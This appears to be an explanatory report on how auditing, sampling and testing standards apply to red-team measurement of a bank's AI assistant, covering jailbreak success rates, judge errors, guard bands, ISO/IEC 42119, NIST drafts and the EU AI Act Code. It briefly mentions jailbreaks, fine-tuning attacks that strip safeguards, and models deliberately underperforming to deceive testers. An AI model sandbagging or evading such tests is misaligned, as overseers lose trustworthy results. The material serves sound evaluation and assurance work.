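The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that many countries adopt. The Irish version of its evidence standard, ISA 500, is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023). In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), including *AS 1105*. Both standards require evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable.

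According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the bank's judge misses half of the successful attacks, sending each prompt 50 times instead of five only gives a narrower interval around the wrong rate.

Which evidence is relevant depends on the error the auditor is looking for. An auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its books looks at later payments and unpaid invoices, because checking the recorded debts won't reveal the missing ones. Similarly, rereading the 30 responses that the judge flagged can reveal false alarms but not missed successes.

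Both standards also roughly rank evidence by reliability. Evidence generally ranks higher if it comes from a knowledgeable outsider, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if it is an original document. An employee's word is not enough by itself to show that a control works. For the bank, this ranks the stored responses above a tester's assurances, and trials that the auditor runs above both.

The auditor also has to test whether records the company produced are accurate and complete. A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information the company received from someone else, which would include replies from the supplier's model. The auditor has to find out how the company received and processed the information, then test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would have prevented changes. CAQ (2025), which represents American audit firms, noted that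 the rule would apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025 and that some firms doubted they could comply.

Re-performance means that the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company's staff carried out. In accounting, the repeat should usually give the same total. In the bank's test, the auditor can expect an exact match only when recalculating the rate from the log. Sending the attacks again produces a new sample, which may give a different rate. If the trials are independent, an auditor who runs 100 of them will see six or fewer successes 97% of the time when the true rate is 3%, and 61% of the time when it is 6%. A small rerun can show that the attacks and the system are real, but it is a weak check on the rate.

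The IAASB is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it. The bank's log would therefore not count as evidence until the auditor had tested it. The new rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, so the current text will probably apply until 2029.

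### Why 59 clean items support a 5% limit

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment. To test this control, an auditor checks a sample of payments and counts the deviations, which are payments without approval. The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, describes a tolerable rate of 5% or less as reasonable for an auditor who relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more for one who also has other evidence. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by checking every payment.

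The arithmetic is the same as for a test in which every attack fails. If 5% of all payments lack approval, the chance that a random sample contains no deviations is 5.1% (0.95⁵⁸) for 58 payments and 4.8% (0.95⁵⁹) for 59. A sample of 59 without a deviation therefore supports the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5%. At 90% confidence, a sample of 45 is enough.

In the PCAOB's example of a sample of 60, the auditor may rely on the control if there are no deviations, but may conclude that the risk is too high if there are two or more. Two deviations in 60 is a rate of only 3.3%, but the auditor would see two or fewer 42% of the time even if the true rate were 5%. To allow one deviation with the same confidence, the auditor needs a sample of 93.

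The international sampling standard, ISA 530, contains several other rules that suit a red-team test. HKICPA's version, *Hong Kong Standard on Auditing 530, Audit Sampling* (2009), requires auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can't test it, for example because the documents are lost. If 50 of the bank's attempts had ended in error messages and nobody could establish what would have happened, this rule would raise the count from 30 to 80, or 8%. The auditor also has to investigate the cause of every deviation, and may treat one as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with strong evidence that it doesn't represent the rest. The bank therefore couldn't dismiss a leaked balance as a fluke just because the assistant refused the next ten times, since an attack that works 3% of the time would usually fail ten times in a row.

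Financial auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. An appendix to AS 2315 combines the sources of assurance in a formula:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a serious error. IR is the chance that such an error arises, CR the chance that the company's controls miss it, and AP the chance that the auditor's other checks also miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can accept of missing it in the sample. In one of the PCAOB's examples, AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, so TD is 33% and a small sample is enough.

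The bank might argue that its filter and a program that searches the logs for leaks justify a smaller red-team test. But AP has to be the log search's miss rate on leaks that got past the filter. If the filter and the log search run on the same language model, wording that gets past one may get past the other, and AP could be close to 100%. TD would then be 10%, and the auditor would need a larger sample.

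### Attackers don't choose at random

Random sampling works well for checking the bank's log, because the log is a complete list and the auditor can draw from any part of it. But the usual 5% tolerable rate would be much too high. If the judge had missed successes in 5% of the 970 unflagged responses, there would be 48 more successes, making the success rate 7.8% instead of 3%. The auditor has to choose a tolerable rate that is small compared with the success rate in dispute.

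Sampling attacks is harder because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Under AS 2315, every item in the population should have a chance of selection. Auditors may also pick items because they look risky, but under both ISA 500 and AS 1105 they can't project the results to the rest of the population. If the bank's testers chose their 200 goals because they looked promising, the 3% applies only to those goals. The bank could instead write 2,000 goals and draw 200 at random, which would support a conclusion about all 2,000.

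Even from a random sample, auditors would learn little about an attacker who looks for the weakest point. If a control fails on 5% of payments, it will miss about 5% of honest mistakes, provided mistakes are no more common on those payments. A dishonest employee who knows which payments escape approval can use those payments for every theft. The PCAOB therefore asks auditors to consider the matter more broadly when a deviation turns out to be deliberate. Every attack on the bank's assistant is deliberate, and an attacker who finds a prompt that always works has no reason to use any other.

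An auditor should therefore want a limit on the attack success rate for the worst goal as well as on the average rate. The testers could make 59 further attempts with each prompt that succeeded at least once. If all 59 failed, the bank could claim with 95% confidence that the prompt's success rate is below 5%.

### What certificates and assurance reports cover

The bank or its supplier may offer the auditor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The certifier checks, among other things, that the company assesses the risks of its AI systems, monitors them, audits itself and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers the certifiers, including how competent their auditors must be.

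Neither standard sets a maximum attack success rate. A company could keep its certificate with a measured rate of 20% if it recorded the risk and planned a remedy. Another could fail with a rate of 0.1% because it had no internal audits. The certificate is still some help because, under AS 1105, a company's records are more reliable when its controls over them work, and the certifier may have examined those controls. The auditor should check that the certificate's scope includes the assistant.

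A report under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, can address the rate directly. An independent practitioner, usually an accountant, compares a specific claim with suitable criteria. The bank would have to state a rate, the goals, how the rate was calculated, the version and the date, because a claim such as "Our assistant is secure" is too vague.

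A practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing suggested the claim was wrong. That wording can be misleading for a red-team result, because someone who tries 20 attacks on a system where 5% of attacks succeed has a 36% chance of seeing none succeed. Auditors judge for themselves when they have enough evidence, so reasonable assurance doesn't mean 95% confidence.

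*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Run their own tests, rely heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
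| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and records | Monitor continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware and sites as well | Look for deliberate deception, inspect without notice | Several million dollars a year |

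Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have relevant experience but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

The second level is an advance for red-team results because auditors who repeat some of a company's tests can catch it publishing only the best results. But the levels describe how deeply auditors look and how much they take on trust, not how many trials they run. One sample conclusion for the first level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new cyberattacks. A reader can't tell from this which success rates the auditors ruled out. An auditor at the second level could reproduce the bank's 3%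 exactly without asking whether the trials were independent.

### Decision rules and guard bands

Testing laboratories have more explicit rules for comparing an uncertain result with a limit. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence, requires them to evaluate measurement uncertainty. A laboratory that reports whether an item meets a requirement also needs a decision rule. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of this as a rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty in such a report. The laboratory normally has to agree on the rule with its customer before the test.

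The main guide to these rules is JCGM 106, available as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It treats every statement that an item meets a limit as an inference with some probability of being true. For an upper limit T, a measured value y and a standard uncertainty u, that probability is

Φ( (T − y) / u )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the bank's 1,000 responses are independent, u is 0.54 percentage points, and the probability that the true rate is below 5% is more than 99.9%. If the responses are worth only 200 independent ones, u is 1.2 points and the probability is 95%.

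The second figure is too high because the bell curve is inaccurate with only six successes. A calculation that doesn't use the bell curve, and treats every rate as equally likely before the test, gives 88%. The guide also assumes that the laboratory has corrected for known systematic errors, so the bank would have to correct for its judge's mistakes before comparing the rate with the limit.

Under the simplest decision rule, *simple acceptance*, an item passes if the measured value is within the limit. A stricter rule adds a guard band, a margin between the limit and the highest measured value that passes. If the bank requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be at most 5%, an assistant can pass with up to 36 successful attacks in 1,000 independent trials, a measured rate of 3.6%. The guard band is then 1.4 percentage points. The table shows how often an assistant would pass under each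 rule.

| True success rate | Simple acceptance (up to 50 successes) | With the guard band (up to 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 4% | 95% | 29% |
| 5% | 54% | 2% |
| 6% | 10% | Under 0.1% |

In the ISO/IEC edition of the guide (2012), the consumer's risk is the risk of accepting a bad item, and the producer's risk is the risk of rejecting a good one. The guard band moves most of the risk from the bank's customers to the bank, which would fail 71% of the time if its true rate were 4%. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021) explains that guard bands can make either a correct acceptance or a correct rejection more likely, so a regulator that has to prove a violation might act only if the measured rate is well above 5%.

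In the bank's case, the margin should protect customers, because a wrong pass would harm them and they have no say in the test. The bank can reduce its own risk by testing more goals, which narrows the interval and lets the bank pass with a higher measured rate.

### Whether the bank's assistant passes

The bank's pass mark is 5% on the upper end of the 95% interval. With the intervals calculated earlier, the assistant passes if the responses are independent (4.3%) and fails if they are fully clustered (6.4%). The log records the number of successes for each goal, so the auditor can see which case the results are closer to. The table applies the design effect, the earlier correction for clustering, to four ways the 30 successes could have occurred.

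| Where the 30 successes occurred | Upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 goals, once each | 4.3% | Pass |
| 15 goals, twice each | 4.8% | Pass |
| 10 goals, three times each | 5.4% | Fail |
| 6 goals, five times each | 6.4% | Fail |

The assistant passes if the correlation between responses to the same goal is below about 0.30. With so few successes, the bank can only roughly estimate that correlation, so an auditor should be wary of the narrow pass in the second row.

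A fail here doesn't prove that the true rate is above 5%, because even in the last row most of the interval lies below 5%. According to the OIML guide, "conformity cannot be decided" when an interval crosses the limit. But the bank hasn't shown that its assistant meets the limit, so the decision rule has to specify what happens next. The bank could withhold the assistant or run a larger test that it planned in advance.

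The plan also has to settle how to allow for clustering, so that the bank can't pick whichever method lets it pass.

### A retest after the fix

Suppose the bank strengthens the identity check and wants to show that the success rate is now below 1%, using a one-sided upper bound at 95% confidence. If it allows c successes, it needs the smallest number of trials n for which

Σ (i from 0 to c) C(n, i) 0.01ⁱ 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

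The left-hand side is the chance that an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% passes. The table gives the required number of independent trials and the chance that a better assistant passes.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% |

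All three plans protect customers about equally well, but the longer ones keep the bank's assistant from failing the test because of one unlucky trial. If its true rate were 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, the assistant would fail the shortest test 45% of the time.

The bank has to pick one row before it starts. Suppose it runs 299 trials, sees a success, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it to 628. Each stopping point on its own has a 5% risk of passing an assistant with a true rate of 1%, but the three together have a risk of about 9%. If the bank wants a second chance, it can plan a two-stage test, which the international standard ISO 10576, *Statistical methods*, allows. For example, it could pass the assistant if there are no successes in 368 trials or, failing that, at most one in 555 trials in total, for a combined risk of about 4%.

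These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. The bank has only 200 goals, so it would have to write at least 99 more to try 299 goals once each. Sending 60 prompts five times each would produce 300 responses, but if every response to the same prompt has the same outcome, a clean result would support a limit of only about 5%. Ideally, all the goals would be new to the engineers who made the fix.

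The judge's mistakes also affect how many trials are enough. Financial auditors call this kind of error nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. If the judge catches only 90% of successful attacks, the bank needs 332 trials without a flagged response instead of 299, unless people read every response.

### When the result expires

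The retest is evidence about the version of the assistant that the testers attacked. If the supplier replaces the model, the earlier trials give no upper bound for the new model, because none of them tested it. Similarly, under ISA 500, financial auditors may use evidence from a previous audit only after checking that it is still relevant and reliable.

Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. A material change to any of them would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditors had reviewed the change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but a one-line edit to the system prompt may have no effect or may stop the model from refusing a request.

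The bank could write its own rule for retesting into the plan. A new model or a change to the identity check would invalidate the result and require all 299 trials again. After a smaller edit, the bank could try 59 new goals once each. If the edit had raised the success rate to 5% or more, there would be at least a 95% chance that one or more of those attempts would succeed. If none did, the bank would have to report the weaker limit of 5% until the next full test, because 59 attempts are too few to show that the rate was still below 1%.

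The result also needs an expiry date, because the supplier can change its servers without telling anyone. AS 2315 recommends selecting items from the whole period under audit where possible. The bank could do this by trying 25 new goals a week for 12 weeks. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through, the bank would have 150 trials on each version and could not pool them. Even if every attack failed, the bank could claim only that the attack success rate was below about 2% for each version.

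## What standards bodies have written on probabilistic tests

The bank chose its own 5% limit, confidence level and retest size of 299 trials. An auditor would find these choices easier to accept if they came from a recognised standard. Several organisations are writing standards and guides for AI testing, but the one international standard devoted to red teaming is still in preparation.

### The software process behind the ISO/IEC series

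The largest project is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, in November as a technical specification, a form ISO uses when a subject is still developing. ISO sells the full text, but a free sample contains the general requirements.

Part 2 requires testers of AI systems to follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, an existing standard for running software tests, and to document their work as its companion, 29119-3, prescribes. The process has three levels. At the organisational level, the bank would write a policy on which assistants need testing and when. At the management level, somebody would plan the red-team test, track its progress and report when it is complete. At the dynamic level, the testers would design the attacks, set up the test accounts, run the attacks and report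 what went wrong.

To decide what to test, the bank lists possible failures, rates the likelihood and severity of each, and chooses a test or another remedy for the most serious. The measured attack success rate is only one part of the likelihood, which also depends on how often attackers try. At a 3% success rate, the bank should expect three successful attacks a month if attackers make 100 attempts in that time, and 300 if they make 10,000.

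The process suits software with predictable results. A test case pairs an input with an expected result, and the tester checks whether the actual result matches. If an attack on the bank's assistant fails four times and succeeds once, the same test case has both passed and failed. Rerunning it once after a repair proves little, just as a single replay can't settle whether a flaw is real. If the attack succeeded 20% of the time before the repair, the tester would need 14 failed attacks in a row to rule out the old rate at 95% confidence.

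Part 2 addresses change over time by describing periodic repetition of the initial model tests as "essential" for consistent performance in use. The free sample doesn't specify a number of repetitions or a confidence level. The clauses on specialist model tests and measures of coverage are in the paid version.

Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2026) lists as a draft, offers guidance on verification and validation. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular use. An attack success rate below 5% on the bank's 200 goals could verify that the system meets the bank's own requirement, but it would be poor validation if real attackers pursue different goals.

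The scope of Part 3 includes simulation, evaluation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Nobody can prove that a language model will always refuse, but the bank might be able to prove that the ordinary code around it releases a balance only to a customer who has logged in. That proof could cover every possible request, so the bank wouldn't need to estimate a success rate for that route.

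### The parts on red teaming and generative AI

Specialists in AI and in software testing are writing Part 7, the red-teaming standard, together. ISO/IEC registered it as a new project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still lists ISO/IEC's text as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

According to its published scope, Part 7 will cover terminology, risks, attack routes, planning, execution and reporting, and will align with the 29119 processes "as appropriate". Much of the bank's test would fit those processes. Its list of goals and stopping point belong in a test plan, its 1,000 attempts in an execution log, and each success in an incident report. The processes also allow unscripted testing, which would include a human attacker who improvises.

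The scope of Part 7 doesn't mention repeated attempts, success rates or uncertainty. It also covers only guidance, whereas Part 2 contains requirements. If the final text keeps to that scope, a company could follow Part 7 and still choose its own way to calculate success rates.

Part 8 covers systems that generate text from text prompts, including the bank's assistant. Smart Cities World reported that Singapore put it forward at a committee meeting in April 2026 to make test results more reproducible and comparable. The project is older, since Part 2 listed it in November 2025. ISO/IEC still classes it as under development, and a working group has produced a draft.

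Part 8 is the more promising of the two for an auditor because its scope includes methods for analysing and interpreting results. But the ISO/IEC proposal excludes "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)". It also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, so it doesn't cover tampering with a model's training data.

Part 8 could still make results comparable without setting a minimum number of prompts if it required testers to state what counts as one trial and the number of attempts per goal.

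### NIST's drafts

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the closest the United States has to official guidance on trials and uncertainty. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Government evaluators in other countries were still citing the draft in July. The guidance is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results.

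Kristen Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what they tested. The draft describes benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. The bank's fixed list of prompts roughly fits that description, but an attacker who changes tactics after every refusal does not.

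According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: the random choice of words in each reply, and the choice of test items from all those the evaluator might have used. In the bank's test, the first causes differences among the five attempts at each goal, and the second comes from the selection of 200 goals. CAISI's companion paper, AI 800-3, provides the mixed models described earlier for estimating both.

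The draft also warns that such an analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format or test conditions. The bank's interval has this limitation. If the testers wrote every prompt in formal English, the interval would not account for attackers who write in slang, however many formal prompts the testers added. The bank could rewrite a sample of the prompts in several styles and report how much the rate changes.

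The draft lets evaluators choose the number of trials per item. It suggests they consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, which would let an auditor check for clustering.

A second draft, AI 200-2, covers assessments of whole AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced it in August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework helps an organisation design its own assessment in four stages, from setting objectives to interpreting the results. The bank could combine a red-team test with a search of its logs and a survey of customers, as long as each helped answer a question the bank had set at the start.

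Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that this framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. An auditor could use the framework to ask why the bank chose its measurements, but not to look up how many attacks are enough.

NIST now gives some of its new drafts a different series number, SP 2400, and writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft published on 9 November, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Comments are due by 18 December. Shared terms would help the bank and its supplier establish whether they had tested the same kind of attack, though their tests could still differ in prompts and number of attempts.

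NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from later that month, is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a system gives people with a task. An uplift study could show whether the assistant makes fraud easier for a thief, which is a different question from how often it leaks a balance.

### What government evaluators have agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. They completed their first best-practice guide in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, so their advice is a good indication of what official testers agree on.

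*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover the bank's test. It excludes red-team testing, even when software runs it. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network may cover these subjects later.

Most of the guide's advice would still improve a red-team test. Evaluators should run several trials per item, record how they combined the results and report the uncertainty. The network notes that setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. If a model acts as judge, evaluators should check it against human labels on a representative sample and keep its logs as well as those of the system under test. Each log should be labelled as a trial run or the final test. The guide also describes preregistration,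 or settling methods before collecting data, as best practice.

The network recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and measure the final result on another, which would be expensive for the bank. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final test. The split matters in red teaming because a tester who refines an attack on one goal until it works, then counts that success, will overstate how well the attack works on new goals.

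With 200 goals, that split would leave 40 to 60 for the final test. If every attack on them failed, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be 7.2% for 40 goals and 4.9% for 60. The bank could therefore support its 5% limit only with the larger set, and only if no attack succeeded. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. The bank would do better to keep all 200 goals for the final test and write others for practice.

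The guide recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, but it sets no minimum. It leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, and whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

### European standards on security and robustness

EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers baseline security for AI models and systems. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a post about European requirements, Woolslayer emphasises continuous reporting of flaws and continuous validation instead of a single check before release. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells such services, but the argument fits a system whose supplier can change it at any time.

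For continuous testing, the bank has to decide in advance on a statistical rule for combining weekly results, and an auditor should see every week's results. Suppose the bank tries 59 new goals every week and raises an alarm after any success. If the true success rate is only 0.1%, about 94% of weeks will be clean, but the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 95%. If the true rate is 5%, the bank will still get two or three clean weeks a year by luck.

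The auditor will still need the attack counts if the supplier states that its model conforms to EN 304 223 or presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

CEN and CENELEC, the organisations behind the European logging standard, are also preparing standards for the AI Act on robustness (prEN 18229-2) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The EU had not formally listed either standard for the Act by October 2026.

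A maximum rate in such a standard would help the bank only if the standard also defined a trial and set a confidence level, because the bank's 3% rate can pass or fail a 5% limit depending on both.

### Fixed limits or the tester's judgement

Princeton's comment says reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions. It cites aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. The comment doesn't name a threshold or a minimum number of runs.

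IEC 61508, one of the cited standards, offers an example from industrial safety, covering systems such as emergency shut-off valves. For a safeguard that rarely has to act, each of the standard's four levels limits the average chance that the safeguard fails when needed. The table adds the number of independent, failure-free trials that would support each limit at 95% confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials |
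|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | 29 |
| 2 | Below 1% | 299 |
| 3 | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

With a scale like this, the bank could set a stricter limit for changing a phone number than for giving a rude reply, because changing the number might let a thief take over an account. The bank would also find it harder to choose a lenient limit after seeing its results. But an average is less reassuring for the assistant than for a valve, because attackers look for the weakest point. Engineers also support claims to the highest levels largely by analysing the design, since tens of thousands of trials are seldom practical.

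Others would let the tester choose the numbers. TechNet (2025), an American technology industry group, asked NIST to give practitioners the flexibility to adapt as AI systems and their risks change. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to meet any fixed limit. The proposal for Part 8 similarly describes a qualitative standard that sets out what an assessment should address.

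Marks, a risk consultant, objects that once a number becomes a target, managers may see a passing score and assume that someone has dealt with the risk. NIST's AI 200-2 draft contains a related warning, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one when people aim for it. For example, the bank's engineers could reduce the measured rate to zero just by blocking the exact wording of the prompts that worked.

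That is a reason to test with prompts the engineers haven't seen, but the bank can do so and keep its limit. MLCommons does both in its grading scheme. It can apply one limit to many models because it also controls the prompts, the judge and the counting method.

Other testers don't yet share those definitions, so a universal minimum number of trials would be easy to evade. A company could meet a 300-trial requirement by sending 60 prompts five times each or holding one conversation of 300 messages, either of which can be much weaker evidence than testing 300 different goals.

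Under ISO/IEC 17025, testing laboratories need a decision rule, but the limit comes from a customer, a regulator or a product standard. A red-team standard could likewise set the definitions and reporting requirements, and leave a banking regulator to decide how often an assistant may leak a customer's account balance.

### Which parts have an agreed method

The ISO/IEC, NIST and network documents are most consistent on how to organise and record a test, and least consistent on how to reach a verdict from the attack results. Some methods in the table come from drafts or benchmark guidance, so they are not yet binding on a red-team test.

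| Part of the test | Method available | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Process and documents | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which Part 2 requires for AI testing | How to record a test case that fails only sometimes |
| Choice of attacks | Start from the most serious risks; use NIST's draft terms | How to sample the goals and match them to real attackers |
| Repetition | Several trials per item | The trial unit, the number of attempts and the treatment of adaptive campaigns |
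| Uncertainty | Report an interval or standard error | The confidence level and the correction for clustering |
| Judge | Compare its verdicts with human labels | The size of the sample and the acceptable error rates |
| Records | Keep full logs, versions and settings | How to prove that the log is complete |
| Verdict | Decision rule, for laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 | The highest acceptable success rate |

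The bank can cite a standard or guide for each entry in the middle column. For each entry in the right column, it has to write down its own choice before the test and explain that choice to the auditor.

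## What laws and regulators ask for

Unlike a voluntary guide, a law can force a company to run a red-team test and hand over the records. The most detailed legal duties come from the EU's AI Act and fall on the bank's supplier rather than the bank. The Act has one set of rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring.

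### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). *Recital 114* (Mishcon de Reya), an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that providers should do the necessary evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market.

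A provider could satisfy Article 55's wording on adversarial testing without measuring how often attacks succeed. If its testers find and block a prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon, and document both steps, they have identified and reduced a risk. The article does not require them to show how often similar prompts still work.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must show the European Commission that its own approach is adequate. The Code of Practice is therefore voluntary, but providers must still meet the underlying duties. Its text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

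The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Leaking a customer's bank balance is not one of them, so the supplier could comply fully without ever testing whether its model reveals one customer's data to another. The supplier's compliance therefore can't replace the bank's own test.

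### What the Code means by a rigorous test

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to have three qualities, which the glossary defines.

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test | Large enough samples, statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, blinded graders |
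| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real use, varied test environments |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results | Successful repetition by an outside party, sharing data and code with the regulator |

This covers much of what an auditor would want, but the third column contains only examples, so a provider may show internal validity in some other way. The examples are also loose. The Code doesn't define a trial, so the bank's test could count as a sample of 1,000 or of 200. A provider can also truthfully report that it measured a test's statistical power even if the test had only a 20% chance of detecting the problem.

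"Consistent" is just as vague, since it could mean identical text or only similar rates. A provider that controls its own model and servers could aim for identical text, but an outsider who reaches the model over the internet can realistically check only that the rates agree within a margin, and the Code doesn't set that margin.

The Code repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art", but it sets no confidence level or maximum attack success rate. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Government evaluators now recommend running several trials per item and reporting a measure of uncertainty. A regulator could therefore argue that a percentage without an uncertainty interval falls short, although no clause explicitly requires one. The provider could reply that the glossary lists statistical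 methods only as examples. A fixed number would settle such arguments, but one that suited questions about biology might make no sense for a test of manipulation.

### Attacks on safeguards and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test how well their safeguards work under attack, including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its restraints). The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thorough the test has to be. Providers also have to consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective in future, which a test on a single day can't measure.

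Appendix 3.2 is more useful for deciding how many attempts to make. It requires testers to match the skill and resources of the people who might realistically misuse the model. If those people could send a prompt 1,000 times, a test with five attempts per goal would be hard to defend. Providers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

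Appendix 3.5 requires that qualified outside evaluators also test the model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the provider searched early and still found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators must have adequate time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, ran from 26 October to 13 November, which is 15 weekdays, five fewer than in the example. This suggests that current practice can fall short of the Code's standard, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

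### Two margins for error

Each provider sets its own limits for acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must account for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers might get around, but the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be. The provider may also express its final estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of a number, however many attacks it has run.

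The provider must explain the margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for safety would no longer hold. That should help with the problem in Anthropic's influence test, where the company declined to apply its own limit after seeing high scores. The public may see only a summary of the report.

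Appendix 2.2 sets a separate margin for the exception that covers models about as safe as an earlier one. The new model's scores on short tests of ability must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Providers must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

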